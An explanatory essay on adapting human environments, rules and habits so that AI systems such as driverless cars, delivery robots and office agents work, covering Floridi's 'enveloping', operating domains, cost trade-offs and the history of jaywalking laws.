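# Changing human environments and behavior to suit AI systems

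## What does it mean to fit the world to a machine?

A dishwasher cleans plates by spraying them with very hot water and strong detergent inside a sealed box, without locating the dirt or scrubbing it off. This works largely because of the box, whose racks hold each plate where the spray can reach it and whose door keeps water off the kitchen floor. People still have to scrape off the leftovers and keep wooden spoons out. A humanoid robot at the sink wouldn't need the box, but it would have to judge every object it picked up. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, imagines such a robot scouring a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistaking a tablet computer for a plate.

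People who want an automated system to work can often improve it until it copes with the world as it is, which is called a system-side improvement. Or they can make an accommodation, which is a change to the system's surroundings, a rule or people's behavior so that the system works. Most machines in daily use depend on both. Newer dishwashers, for example, have sensors that measure how cloudy the water is, but their owners still scrape the plates.

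### Floridi's idea of enveloping

In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) uses "envelop" to mean turning ordinary surroundings into ones where a machine of limited abilities can operate. He took the term from robotics, where a robot's envelope, or reach envelope, is the three-dimensional space it can reach. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor cannot travel to a part, so engineers make sure the part arrives inside the envelope.

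Enveloping used to be limited to machines that came with their envelope, such as dishwashers, and to factories and warehouses, where companies built the envelope themselves. Floridi claims that it has since spread into houses, offices and streets, over decades and mostly unnoticed. *Enveloping the World* lists signs of this, including the growing numbers of sensors, radio tags, satellites and online documents. Floridi says enveloping has gone very far in financial markets, where all the relevant data are machine-readable (laid out so that software can extract the meaning without interpreting it as a person would) and programs trade on them in fractions of a second. More recently, Floridi, Buttaboni and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)* to websites that owners lay out for AI agents.

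Floridi explains why changing the surroundings helps so much by distinguishing difficulty, the skill a task demands, from complexity, the number of steps and amount of memory it takes. Tying a shoelace is difficult but not complex, while washing a hundred plates is complex but not difficult. Computers handle long sequences of steps well and delicate skills badly, so enveloping helps them by replacing difficulty with complexity, which is worthwhile even when removing a little difficulty adds a lot of complexity. Massimo Durante, in a Syndicate symposium on Floridi's book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains a related point by comparing chess with football. The rules of chess specify every move a player can make, whereas the rules of football only forbid some of the things people might do with a ball. The closer an activity is to chess, the easier it is for a program to simulate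 it and predict what happens next, and much of enveloping consists of making activities more like chess.

In 2011 Floridi applied this idea to driverless vehicles. He wrote that they were getting around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because machines had become intelligent. The record since then supports him only in part. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, runs rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers still use those streets, so better vehicles must account for a large share of the success. But the incidents that took Waymo's cars off the freeways in November 2026 were mostly incursions into construction zones, where work crews had disrupted the usual order of the road. Driverless cars may depend on that order more than their uneventful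 trips suggest.

Floridi was uneasy about enveloping from the start. He asked whether technologies would empower people or force them to adjust because adjusting is the best way, "or sometimes the only way", to make things work. In the 2011 piece, he was ready to tolerate adjustment where little was at stake or while waiting for a better design, and he hoped that designers who foresaw the demands on users could lower what he called the "anthropological costs". In a later interview, Floridi and Chojnowski come to a reason to expect that people will be the ones who adjust. Floridi says that human beings are malleable and rather lazy, while the machines are rigid.

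Floridi also holds that enveloping will continue whatever anyone thinks of it. In his reply to Durante, he treats how to manage the process as the open question. Alessandro Blasimme, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, remarks that the book leaves little room for stopping the process or seriously interfering with it. The dishwasher example does not support so strong a claim, since anyone who dislikes the machine can wash dishes by hand. The claim is more plausible for a road network or a banking system, which no single user can leave as easily.

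### Settings, rules and behavior

Accommodations can change a physical setting, a rule, or only what people do. Heavy fog or a splash of mud may hide a stop sign from a car's camera, and Robbins describes a road with built-in sensors that would alert the car to the sign directly. A legislature could bar pedestrians and cyclists from roads that driverless cars use, much as jaywalking laws once kept pedestrians out of the way of ordinary cars. Someone whose voice assistant fails to understand whole sentences may switch to two-word commands.

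Distinguishing these changes is useful because they come about in different ways. A rule has an author and a date, and people who object to it know where to complain. Sensors in a road at least require a budget. But nobody proposed the habit of barking commands at a device. The speaker probably never decided on it, and after a year may not remember talking to the device any other way.

In practice, one kind of change tends to lead to the others. On a fully enveloped road, as Robbins pictures it, signs and lane markings emit signals, the law admits only driverless cars, and people have therefore learned to walk elsewhere. Blasimme uses "enveloping" more broadly, to include supplying suitable data, reorganizing whole sectors such as health care so that AI can deliver their services, and reforming ethical norms and regulation so that people will trust automated decisions and regard them as legitimate.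 This last reform, unlike a sensor in a road or a change in phrasing, alters the standard by which people judge the system.

### The operating domain

How much accommodation a system needs depends on the conditions it can already handle. Engineers of driverless vehicles use the term "operational design domain", here shortened to "operating domain", for the stated conditions under which a system's makers intend it to work. The standard definition from driving, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), covers weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic and road features. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the idea to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026).

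Every deployed system has such a domain, even if only an implicit one, because its makers can build and test for only some of the world's conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that nobody can list every situation a car might meet. The system may still work outside the conditions its makers considered, but they have no particular reason to expect it to.

Makers have not always written these limits down. Robbins complained in 2019 that Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not say in what circumstances they should use its cars' autonomous mode. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) found the same gap in the general-purpose models of that time, such as GPT-3. Khlaaf argued that without a defined domain, these models had so many possible uses, each with its own risks, that nobody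 could evaluate the safety of a model as a whole. She proposed that their developers adopt operating domains too.

Regulation now pushes vehicle makers to state the conditions in which their autonomous systems can drive. A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A few months earlier, the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described the draft of one of the texts. Under that draft, manufacturers must describe the system's geographic limits and the road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users it can handle.

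Such a description is hard to write. It must list the parameters, their permitted ranges, and the relations among them. For instance, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. Christensen and colleagues observe that experts can hardly define some of these relations in advance, especially those involving weather, so they derive the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition adds a score to the conditions near it, and the score falls with distance. A new condition counts as inside the domain if its combined score passes a threshold. They tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and an aviation case, and they acknowledge that any operating domain remains an approximation of the real conditions.

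*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which applies the idea to farm machinery, discusses a standard format with two modes for handling conditions that a description omits. The restrictive mode treats them as outside the domain, and the permissive mode treats them as inside it. If a description mentions rain but not snow, the tractor can operate in snow only under the permissive mode.

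Christensen and colleagues treat each operating condition as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and the domain as a region of that space. The same framing can describe the choice between changing the system and changing the world. Let *D* be the region of conditions a system can really handle, which the stated domain only estimates, and let *W* be the set of conditions it will meet in a particular place. The system fits the place when *W* ⊆ *D*, that is, when it can handle every condition it will meet there. This fit can be achieved by improving the system, which enlarges *D*, or by making an accommodation, which alters *W*. For example, better cameras that can read a muddy stop sign enlarge *D*, while a transmitter that makes the mud irrelevant alters *W*.

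### Restriction and preparation

Keeping a system out of places it does not fit is different from accommodating it, but the term "envelope" has been used for both. Floridi uses it for what makes a machine successful. Robbins borrowed the term for what makes a machine acceptable, by confining it to surroundings where it can do its work without hurting anyone. His extreme example is a machine with rotating blades and swinging hammers whose workings nobody understands. It could still appear in the protected arena of *Robot Wars*, a television contest between fighting robots. Robbins argues that to draw the right boundary, people need to know a system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and limits, but not how it reaches each decision.

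California restricted Waymo in this way. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". The department changed Waymo's permit on November 11, and Potter adds that the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply. These changes reduced the cars' operating domain without altering the freeways or the habits of other drivers on them.

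A single measure can both restrict a machine and accommodate it. The fence around a factory robot protects workers and also keeps out stray objects that the robot could not handle. Motive is therefore a poor basis for classifying a measure, and a better one is who has to change. A rule is a restriction if it binds the machine and an accommodation if it binds the people around it, even if the legislature passed it for their safety. A ban on walking near driverless cars might save lives, but it would still be an accommodation because pedestrians would have to take longer routes.

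Accommodation also differs from preparing society for harms that AI may cause. Suppose a family agrees on a secret word so that a swindler with a cloned voice cannot pass for a son in trouble. The family has changed its behavior because of AI, but the change makes the voice-cloning system's output less damaging and does not help the system work. The man who barks commands at his voice assistant, by contrast, has changed his behavior so that the assistant will play the radio.

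### A first definition of alignment

Alignment means that an AI system acts in line with what people intend or value. People disagree about the exact definition, including whose intentions and values should count. Khlaaf quotes a definition under which designers should ensure that a system's goals and behavior match human values for as long as it operates.

Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as a kind of safety. She argues that alignment belongs with what engineers call requirements, which express what the people with a stake in a system want from it. Safety concerns harm to others, including harm from a system that does just what its makers intended. In her example, a driverless car needs to turn. The requirement is that it get into the correct lane. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, traveling at a legal speed, accelerate,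 slow down or corner at more than two meters per second squared. Other drivers may have to make room for the car, but that figure in effect limits how sharply they have to react. It is hard to think of an equivalent limit for a household that has changed the way it talks.

Accommodation poses a more direct problem for the definition of alignment. On the plain definition, alignment is a match between what a system does and what people intend or value, and that match can improve because either the system or the people have changed. In a conversation among Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis (2025), Floridi remarks that a visitor who finds clean dishes in his house cannot tell whether he or the dishwasher cleaned them. He is warning against inferring understanding from good output, but the remark applies equally to a good fit between people and a system. For example, a voice assistant might carry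 out 60 of every 100 requests in its first month and 95 of every 100 a year later. Its engineers may have improved the speech recognition, or the household may have learned which phrases work and stopped asking for the things that never did.

Playing the first month's requests to the voice assistant a year later would show whether the system improved or the household adapted. If it still fails on 40 of every 100, the household adapted. That need not be a problem, just as it is no hardship to load a dishwasher so that the plates face the spray. The case on Blasimme's list in which people's norms change until they accept the automated decision as legitimate is harder to test. Old recordings are little help there, because the people judging them have changed too.

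## When is it cheaper to change the setting than the system?

Animals face much the same choice as the makers of machines. An animal that does badly where it lives can adapt, move elsewhere, or change its environment. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh examines the third option in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996). He starts by noting that a body built for speed on flat ground is unlikely to be nimble on rocks as well, so an animal that can clear a path through the rocks gets more out of the body it already has.

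Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels from a shop to a nearby apartment building, and curbs keep stopping it. Its maker could give it better wheels, which would be a system-side improvement. The maker could also move the service to a district without curbs or persuade the city to lower them. Either would be an accommodation and a small part of what Floridi calls enveloping. The cheapest option depends on how many curbs there are and on what makes the job hard for the robot.

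### Kirsh's task graph

Kirsh separates a creature's whole environment from its task environments, each of which contains only what matters to one task. He represents a task as a directed graph, in which points are states and arrows are actions that lead from one state to another. A complete description also needs a starting state, a goal, a rule that gives the consequence of each action, and a measure of the time, energy or risk each step involves. Performing the task means following the arrows from the start to the goal.

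A delivery robot without an arm can't press an elevator button as a resident can, so it can't reach anyone above the ground floor. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) makes the general point that agents with different senses and abilities face different task environments even when their physical surroundings and goals are identical. A change to the building that residents barely notice may therefore transform the task for the robot.

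Kirsh treats a creature's way of doing a task as a fixed procedure and asks how the creature can alter the graph so that the procedure works better. One way, which Kirsh calls "Just Say No", is to remove some of the initial states. A beaver that passes over streams it could not dam improves both its average and its worst results. The robot's operator would do the same by refusing orders on snowy days, although by the definitions used here that restricts the robot's operating domain and is not an accommodation. Kirsh's "Routine Maintenance" also keeps bad states from arising, but it requires physical work. If the building's caretaker shovels the path by seven every morning, the robot never has to cross snow. The operator could advertise the same rate of successful deliveries under either policy.

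Changing the available actions usually takes a tool. New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs and use them to pull insects from holes that their beaks can't search. The robot's equivalent might be a wireless link, installed by the building's owner, that lets it call the elevator. An arm bolted to the robot would serve the same purpose, but as an improvement to the system rather than the setting. Kirsh has little need for this distinction, since the crow both makes the hook and eats the insect, but it matters more when different companies own the robot and the elevator.

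Another option is to keep the actions and change their consequences. Lowering a high curb means that "drive forward" puts the robot on the sidewalk instead of tipping it onto its side. Kirsh's own example changes what the creature knows about the consequences. He imagines a lion that can attack a herd at once, with an expected return of 4.5 units, or first climb a hill to see how the herd is arranged. That knowledge raises the expected return of attacking to 5, so the climb is worthwhile if it takes away less than half a unit. Kirsh counts this "Scouting Ahead" as a change to the graph because the graph includes the expected cost of getting from one state to another.

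People can help a robot by telling it about conditions on its route in advance. Suppose market stalls block the direct route on half of all days. That route takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 when blocked, while a longer route always takes 16. A robot that can't find out beforehand should always take the longer route, because the direct one averages 20 minutes. If the stallholders report each morning whether they are setting up, the robot can choose the faster route each day, and its average falls to 13 minutes. This gives the stallholders an extra daily task but doesn't require them to move their stalls.

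Finally, some changes add choice points. A stone hammer lets a chimpanzee crack some nuts that it couldn't crack before, so it has a reason to sort nuts for the first time. Parcel lockers in the lobby would give the robot a new state, "parcel in locker", and a new decision about whether to wait for a recipient who is out. They would also shorten the robot's path to the goal, because the recipient would do the last part of the delivery.

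Sipper (2001), in *On the Origin of Environments by Means of Natural Selection*, tested how much changing the environment can improve the performance of a fixed program. He simulated a simple robot that drives toward light and kept its program the same while a genetic algorithm, which breeds better solutions from the best of many random ones, arranged lamps to lead it around walls to a target. The score combined travel time, the number of lamps and how far the robot missed its marks, with lower scores being better. When the algorithm could move only the lamps, the best layouts averaged 806. When it could also move five inner walls, they averaged 351 and needed a single lamp. However, the score did not penalize moving walls, and the walls served only as obstacles. The experiment is good evidence that a better setting can make up for a crude machine, but it did not test whether the better setting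 is worth the expense.

### Making the same task easier to think through

Other changes leave every state and action as it was but reduce the mental work of choosing among them. Kirsh calls this improving the "cognitive congeniality" of an environment. In his example, two players take turns picking cards numbered from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The game has the same graph as tic-tac-toe but is much harder to play. If the players lay the cards out in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, they can look for a winning line instead of doing sums.

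People make such changes all the time, often with their hands. Kirsh reports that people who had to count 30 mixed coins without touching or pointing at them got the wrong answer more than half the time. The error rate fell to about 35 percent when they could point and to about 20 percent when they could move the coins. For the delivery robot, the building's owner might repaint the apartment numbers in large, uniform figures at camera height. The routes through the building would stay the same, but the robot would have less trouble telling 4B from 48.

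An experimenter can change a software agent's surroundings while keeping everything else the same. In *EnvOpt*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents that do office work in programs such as Slack and Gmail. They kept the agent's model and its harness, the software around the model, the same and had a second AI agent reorganize the workspace. The second agent turned emails into plain text and wrote a cheat sheet of commands that the working agent would otherwise have had to look up. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, the share of tasks completed rose from 2.3 to 16.7 percent, and the cost of running the agent fell by 73 percent. New tools alone, which are closer to Kirsh's added actions, raised completion only to 6.3 percent, so most of the improvement depended on reorganizing the information.

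### Keeping the surroundings predictable

Many of these changes need upkeep, because snow falls again and people leave bicycles in hallways. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond studied this upkeep as a subject in itself. In *Learning and Enforcement* (Hammond, 1990), he argued that people have imposed much of the regularity that looks natural, to make planning and learning easier. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) argued that machines could also create and maintain regularities as well as discover them.

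The fullest account of changing the setting is *The stabilization of environments* (Hammond, Converse and Grass, 1995), which lists six kinds of stability. Sotala quotes the list at length in *Simplifying the environment* (2016). Stability of location means keeping things where they belong, such as outgoing parcels always on the same shelf in the shop. Stability of schedule means that residents expect deliveries at five o'clock, and stability of resource availability means that a charging point is kept free. The other three kinds concern habits. An agent can satisfy the same goals together each time, for example by collecting returns on every delivery trip. It can reuse a familiar plan even where a better one might exist, and it can arrange cues, such as a parcel left by the door in view of the robot's camera.

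When a setting is stable, the agent can stop checking it. If the charging point is always free, the robot needs no plan for finding it occupied. But somebody has to keep it free every day, including days when the robot doesn't come. Agre and Horswill call some of this stabilization "background maintenance" and describe how hospitals control infection. Staff can't see whether a surface is sterile, so they disinfect everything on a routine, and they would go on washing their hands even if the hospital briefly had no patients.

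In most of Hammond's examples, people organize their own socks and drinking glasses. Kirsh notes that the agent itself, an automatic mechanism or other members of its group can do this work. For a delivery robot, the "other members" are mostly residents and caretakers, who may not think of themselves as part of its group. Sotala suggests that advanced AI systems might do the work themselves, because almost any goal is easier to pursue in a simpler world. That is speculation, and when a reader asked about one of his examples, the Go program AlphaGo, he couldn't offer a source that he would cite formally.

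### Where the costs cross

*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) describes a general way to make this decision. The planner lists the possible modifications, assigns each a cost, and looks for the set that best serves some objective at the lowest cost. The list may include changes to the robot itself, so the planner can compare better wheels with lower curbs.

A developer pays once to improve a system and can then use the improvement everywhere, whereas a change to the setting has to be paid for again in each new place but can serve every machine there. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) analyze the value of such shared changes for reducing harms that a machine causes while doing its job properly, such as a driverless car jolting its passengers over potholes. The net benefit of a change is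 the total harm it prevents across all the machines, minus its cost. They suggest that it may be best to lower the speed limit on a little-used road but fill the potholes on a busy one. Warehouses are a favorable case because so many robots share one building. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for the robots and turned the air conditioning units to blow to the side.

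Which option is cheaper can depend on the number of places that would have to change. Suppose a company can improve its delivery robot to handle any city as it is, for $100 million, or have each city adapt its curbs, doors and elevators, for $2 million per city. The robot works equally well either way. Adapting the cities is cheaper if there are fewer than 50 of them, and improving the robot is cheaper if there are more.

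Now suppose that the company pays only a tenth of the cost of adapting each city, and the city and its residents pay the rest. Each city then costs the company $200,000, so it prefers adaptation to a better robot for up to 500 cities. Between 50 and 500 cities, it will choose the option that costs more overall. At 200 cities, for example, the company spends $40 million on adaptation instead of $100 million on a better robot, while the cities and their residents spend $360 million. Whether or not that is fair to them, the total is $300 million more than the better robot would have cost.

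In general, suppose improving the system costs *F*, adapting one place costs *c*, and the developer pays a share *s* of that. Adaptation is then cheaper overall for fewer than *F*/*c* places, and cheaper for the developer for fewer than *F*/(*sc*). A developer who pays half the cost of adaptation will switch to improving the system at twice *F*/*c* places, and one who pays a hundredth at a hundred times *F*/*c*. The cities could do better by paying for the improvement together, since 200 of them could cover the $100 million with $500,000 each. But a single city that wants the service can lower its curbs for $1.8 million, which isn't enough to pay for a better robot.

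Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that changing a machine's model after it is in use takes its designer's knowledge or a trip back to the manufacturer, while any user can move a rug. They surveyed 180 people about a household robot that splashes the walls as it cleans, and 74 percent said they would put up a protective sheet. Of those, 64 percent said they would pay $10 for the sheet if the manufacturer did not supply it, which is nearly half of everyone surveyed. People may not do what they say in a survey, but the answers suggest that a manufacturer could leave many small fixes to its customers.

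Maintenance also changes the break-even points. If each adapted city spends $200,000 a year on maintenance, the cost per city over ten years rises to $4 million, and the overall break-even falls from 50 cities to 25, assuming the improved robot needs no extra maintenance. Some accommodations, such as lowered curbs, also help people with wheelchairs and strollers, so only part of their cost should be attributed to the robot.

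Li and colleagues' figures allow a real comparison, though on a much smaller scale. Reorganizing the office workspace had a one-time cost of about $150. On their 200 test tasks, it cut the cost of running Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 15 cents a task, so it would pay for itself after roughly 970 tasks. Accommodations save less as systems become cheaper to run. With Claude Opus 4.8, a larger and more expensive model, the same reorganization saved about $1.39 a task and would pay for itself after only about 110 tasks. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper and newer model, it saved less than 2 cents a task and would take about 9,000 tasks to pay for itself.

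Waiting for a better system can also get more done for less money than changing the setting. Haiku 5.5 completed 20.7 percent of the tasks in the original workspace for $4.83, while the older Haiku 4.5 completed 16.7 percent in the reorganized one for $11.55. A user who waited would have had the better result, and other people would have paid to develop the newer model. The best choice for that user was to have both the newer model and the reorganized workspace, where Haiku 5.5 completed 32.8 percent of the tasks, almost as many as the far more expensive Claude Opus 5 completed in the original one.

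Some accommodations also did damage. In a set of programming tasks, the second agent added an automatic check that saved time on one batch of bug fixes but rejected correct fixes in the next. In a set of data tasks, it built a tool that split database commands at every semicolon, including those inside quoted text. The error went unnoticed for four rounds and raised costs in all of them, because the working agent kept redoing its own work when the tool was at fault. A budget that includes only the cost of making a change leaves out these later costs.

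### Tasks that belong to other people

Kirsh warns that a change to the environment can be good for one task and bad overall. Chimpanzees that leave a good nutcracking stone where they will next need it avoid having to search for it, but predators may use the stone to work out where to wait. He judges a change by its effect on all of a creature's tasks. A change is good if it improves one task and worsens none, or if the gains in some tasks outweigh the losses in others.

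The latter test is reasonable for a single animal, because the animal that loses a little safety also eats the nuts. In an apartment building, the tasks belong to different people. Suppose the owner removes a bench from the lobby so that the robot can turn around, which makes every delivery a minute faster. An elderly tenant who used to rest there on her way back from the shops now has nowhere to sit. The minutes saved over a year may well add up to more than she has lost, but they go to the delivery company and its customers.

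Her loss also won't count in the calculation unless someone includes it. Without it, the bench would be like one of Sipper's walls, an obstacle with no other known purpose. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's method, the person who changes the setting, typically the machine's user, lists the possible modifications and decides how much each harm matters. The method limits how far a modification may slow the machine down, but sets no such limit for other people who use the room.

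Delivery robots already slow people down on sidewalks. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found in its fieldwork that people routinely step aside, pause or change their route for the robots, which rarely do the same for them. The study calls this "robot privilege". Each delay is tiny, but if a robot makes 50 trips a day, meets 40 people on each trip and delays each person by three seconds, those people lose a total of 100 minutes a day. That time should be counted in the $2 million it costs to adapt a city, but it is easy to leave out because no pedestrian will bill for it.

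## Did cars need new rules for pedestrians, and do driverless cars need them again?

In 1910, people in American cities walked, traded and played in the roadway. By 1930, most of them agreed that busy streets were for vehicles and that people on foot should enter them only at crossings. This was not strictly an accommodation to an automated system, since the cars had human drivers. But it was the same sort of change, because people altered a rule and a habit so that a machine could do what its makers sold it to do. The historian Peter Norton (2007) traces how this happened in *Street Rivals*.

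### Streets before jaywalking

Wagons, streetcars, pushcart vendors, pedestrians and children once shared the same streets, and custom allowed anyone to use them who didn't endanger or obstruct others. During a safety campaign in 1914, the Chamber of Commerce of Rome, New York, asked people not to manicure their nails on the streetcar tracks. The law mostly allowed this free use too. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* cites a Chicago traffic survey that found, as late as 1926, that nothing stopped a pedestrian from using any part of any street at any time.

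Cars made sharing the street deadly. Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Most judges, juries and newspapers blamed the drivers. In 1923, a New York traffic court judge said driving was a privilege that the state could limit as it liked or withdraw.

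The obvious way to protect pedestrians was to restrict cars. In 1906, the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour, and by 1919 Indiana had raised its limit only from eight to ten. Police could hardly enforce such limits, so some people wanted governors, devices that would keep a car from exceeding a set speed. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for an ordinance that would have made engines cut out at 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and their allies paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by seven to one.

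A car limited to ten miles per hour could have shared the street with pedestrians under the old customs, but few people would have had much reason to buy one. Norton argues that speed made cars worth having and also put them at odds with the accepted use of streets. Without new rules for pedestrians, cars could still run, but they couldn't run fast in a crowded city without killing people or frightening them away.

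The car clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who called themselves "motordom", saw the danger to their business. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his colleagues that bad publicity about deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on driving. He wanted city people to believe that streets were made for vehicles, which would make pedestrians responsible for their own safety.

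### Ridicule and the Los Angeles ordinance

Rules alone failed to control pedestrians. Cities began painting crosswalks in 1915, but most pedestrians ignored them. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with their parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement. Most judges also opposed controls on pedestrians. In 1921, an Illinois judge struck down Joliet's requirement that people cross at right angles or on crosswalks.

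Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and "jaywalker" at first meant someone who didn't know how to walk in a city, including anyone who got in other pedestrians' way. By 1909, drivers were using the word against people in the roadway, partly in reply to "joy rider", the pedestrians' insult for reckless motorists. In 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit shouted it through a megaphone at careless pedestrians in Syracuse. San Francisco's 1920 safety campaign pulled people into mock outdoor courts and lectured them in front of crowds. In Grand Rapids, Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable among horses but was now dangerous. New York's version had a print run of 600,000.

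Some people fought back. A Michigan couple collected about 15 of the Boy Scouts' cards by crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks. Others tried to popularize the term "jay driver", but it never caught on. Norton suggests that the term lacked a backer as strong as the motor industry and that drivers looked too powerful and modern to pass for bumpkins.

Los Angeles used both law and ridicule to change how pedestrians behaved. A coalition led by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, to draft a traffic ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. It required downtown pedestrians to keep to the crosswalks and obey signals, but let them stop traffic by raising a hand where there were no signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement, and for a week every local radio station broadcast nightly talks on the new rules. Police then blew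 whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that passersby would stare. Not fining them also kept the cases away from judges, who might have sided with the pedestrians. E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club called the ridicule of fellow citizens "far more effective than any other means". After some months, police began making more arrests, and the ordinance became a model for other cities.

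The industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank accident forms, drew its own conclusions from the completed ones and sent back statistics for publication. Before any forms had come back, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. By late 1924, a New York magistrate was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. In five large newspapers, Norton found 119 articles that used some form of the word "jaywalking" through 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

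Children learned the new rule at school. In 1925, a student jury in Detroit, watched by 1,300 children, convicted a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentenced him to wash blackboards for a week. Many adults kept crossing where they pleased, but by 1930 most people accepted that a pedestrian who held up traffic was in the wrong.

### How much of this was the industry's doing?

Later accounts are often simpler than Norton's article. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2018 that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States only because manufacturers lobbied for it. Norton's article attributes much of the campaign against jaywalking to car clubs, dealers, a taxi company, police and safety reformers, with the manufacturers' chamber becoming prominent only after the Cincinnati vote.

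Norton also describes historians who explain the motor city differently. Scott Bottles concluded that the public in Los Angeles chose cars over mass transit. Clay McShane gave more weight to an alliance between motoring groups and city planners, who wanted to rebuild downtowns anyway. Peter Baldwin found that pedestrians in Hartford gave up the streets under pressure from traffic rules and safety measures.

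Some of Norton's own evidence fits these other explanations. Cincinnati's voters rejected the speed governor, although after a one-sided campaign. Lefferts admitted that it wasn't very hard to sell pedestrian control to people who already thought like motorists. Fear must also have kept many people out of the roadway without any campaign, since parents had to keep their children out of it whoever they thought it belonged to. The industry's campaign better explains why the blame moved to pedestrians than why people got out of the way. This matters for driverless cars because they could remove much of the fear.

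### The dispute of 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found in its 2019 final report that the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. The board said the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the human safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency.

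The software had in effect relied on people to obey a traffic rule. Rules against jaywalking reduce the number of people in the roadway, but cars will still encounter some, as they did after the campaigns of the 1920s. A car that works only where everyone obeys the rules has a much smaller operating domain than a map of the city's crosswalks would suggest.

A few months later, a reporter for *The Verge* asked the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng whether driverless cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng, whose venture fund invested in the driverless car company Drive.AI, thought many could at a crosswalk, but pointed out that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous in any case. He proposed working with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate, rather than building AI to solve the pogo stick problem. He also made the request in the Los Angeles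 Times: "Please be lawful and please be considerate." The request made engineering sense, because road markings and stoplights help software recognize that someone is about to cross.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who also studies AI, replied that Ng was changing the goal to make the job easier. He said that if driverless cars were safe only when kept apart from pedestrians and human drivers, the technology already existed in the form of trains.

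The roboticist Rodney Brooks was harsher in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. The industry had promised that its cars would end traffic deaths on existing roads, and now it seemed to promise this only if everyone else changed. If governments could change everyone's behavior by asking, he wrote, they should ask people today not to drive drunk and save thousands of lives without any new cars. He noted that driverless trains run behind glass walls and doors, or with staff to watch over the passengers. He also objected that a company can ask its customers to put up with inconvenience in return for a product, but the pedestrians whose behavior Ng wanted to change might never ride in the cars.

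Ng answered that people have always adjusted to new forms of transport. They learned not to stand on railroad tracks, and drivers learned to slow down near school buses because children might run out. The railroad example supports him only if driverless cars have something like tracks, so that people know exactly where the danger is. The school bus example works against him, because the drivers, whose vehicles could kill a child, are the ones who adjust, and nobody relies on the children to behave predictably.

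Others made a better case for training people. Maya Pindeus, whose London start-up modeled pedestrian behavior for driverless car companies, pointed to public awareness campaigns in Germany in the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths there fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. Cars, roads and emergency medicine also improved in those decades, so the campaigns can't have caused the whole drop, but they probably cost far less than rebuilding streets.

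Replying to readers, Brooks wrote that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, over decades. He disagreed with companies that had promised cars that would fit into existing streets within a few years. Uber and Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that they still intended to build such cars, without relying on changes in human behavior.

### Why a car that always stops invites people to cross

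Ng's request concerned cars that couldn't yet cope with pedestrians. Adam Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) considers what would happen once they could. It summarizes his article in a planning journal, which treats crossing the street as a game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. On the street, pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car won't be drunk or distracted, and it will always brake.

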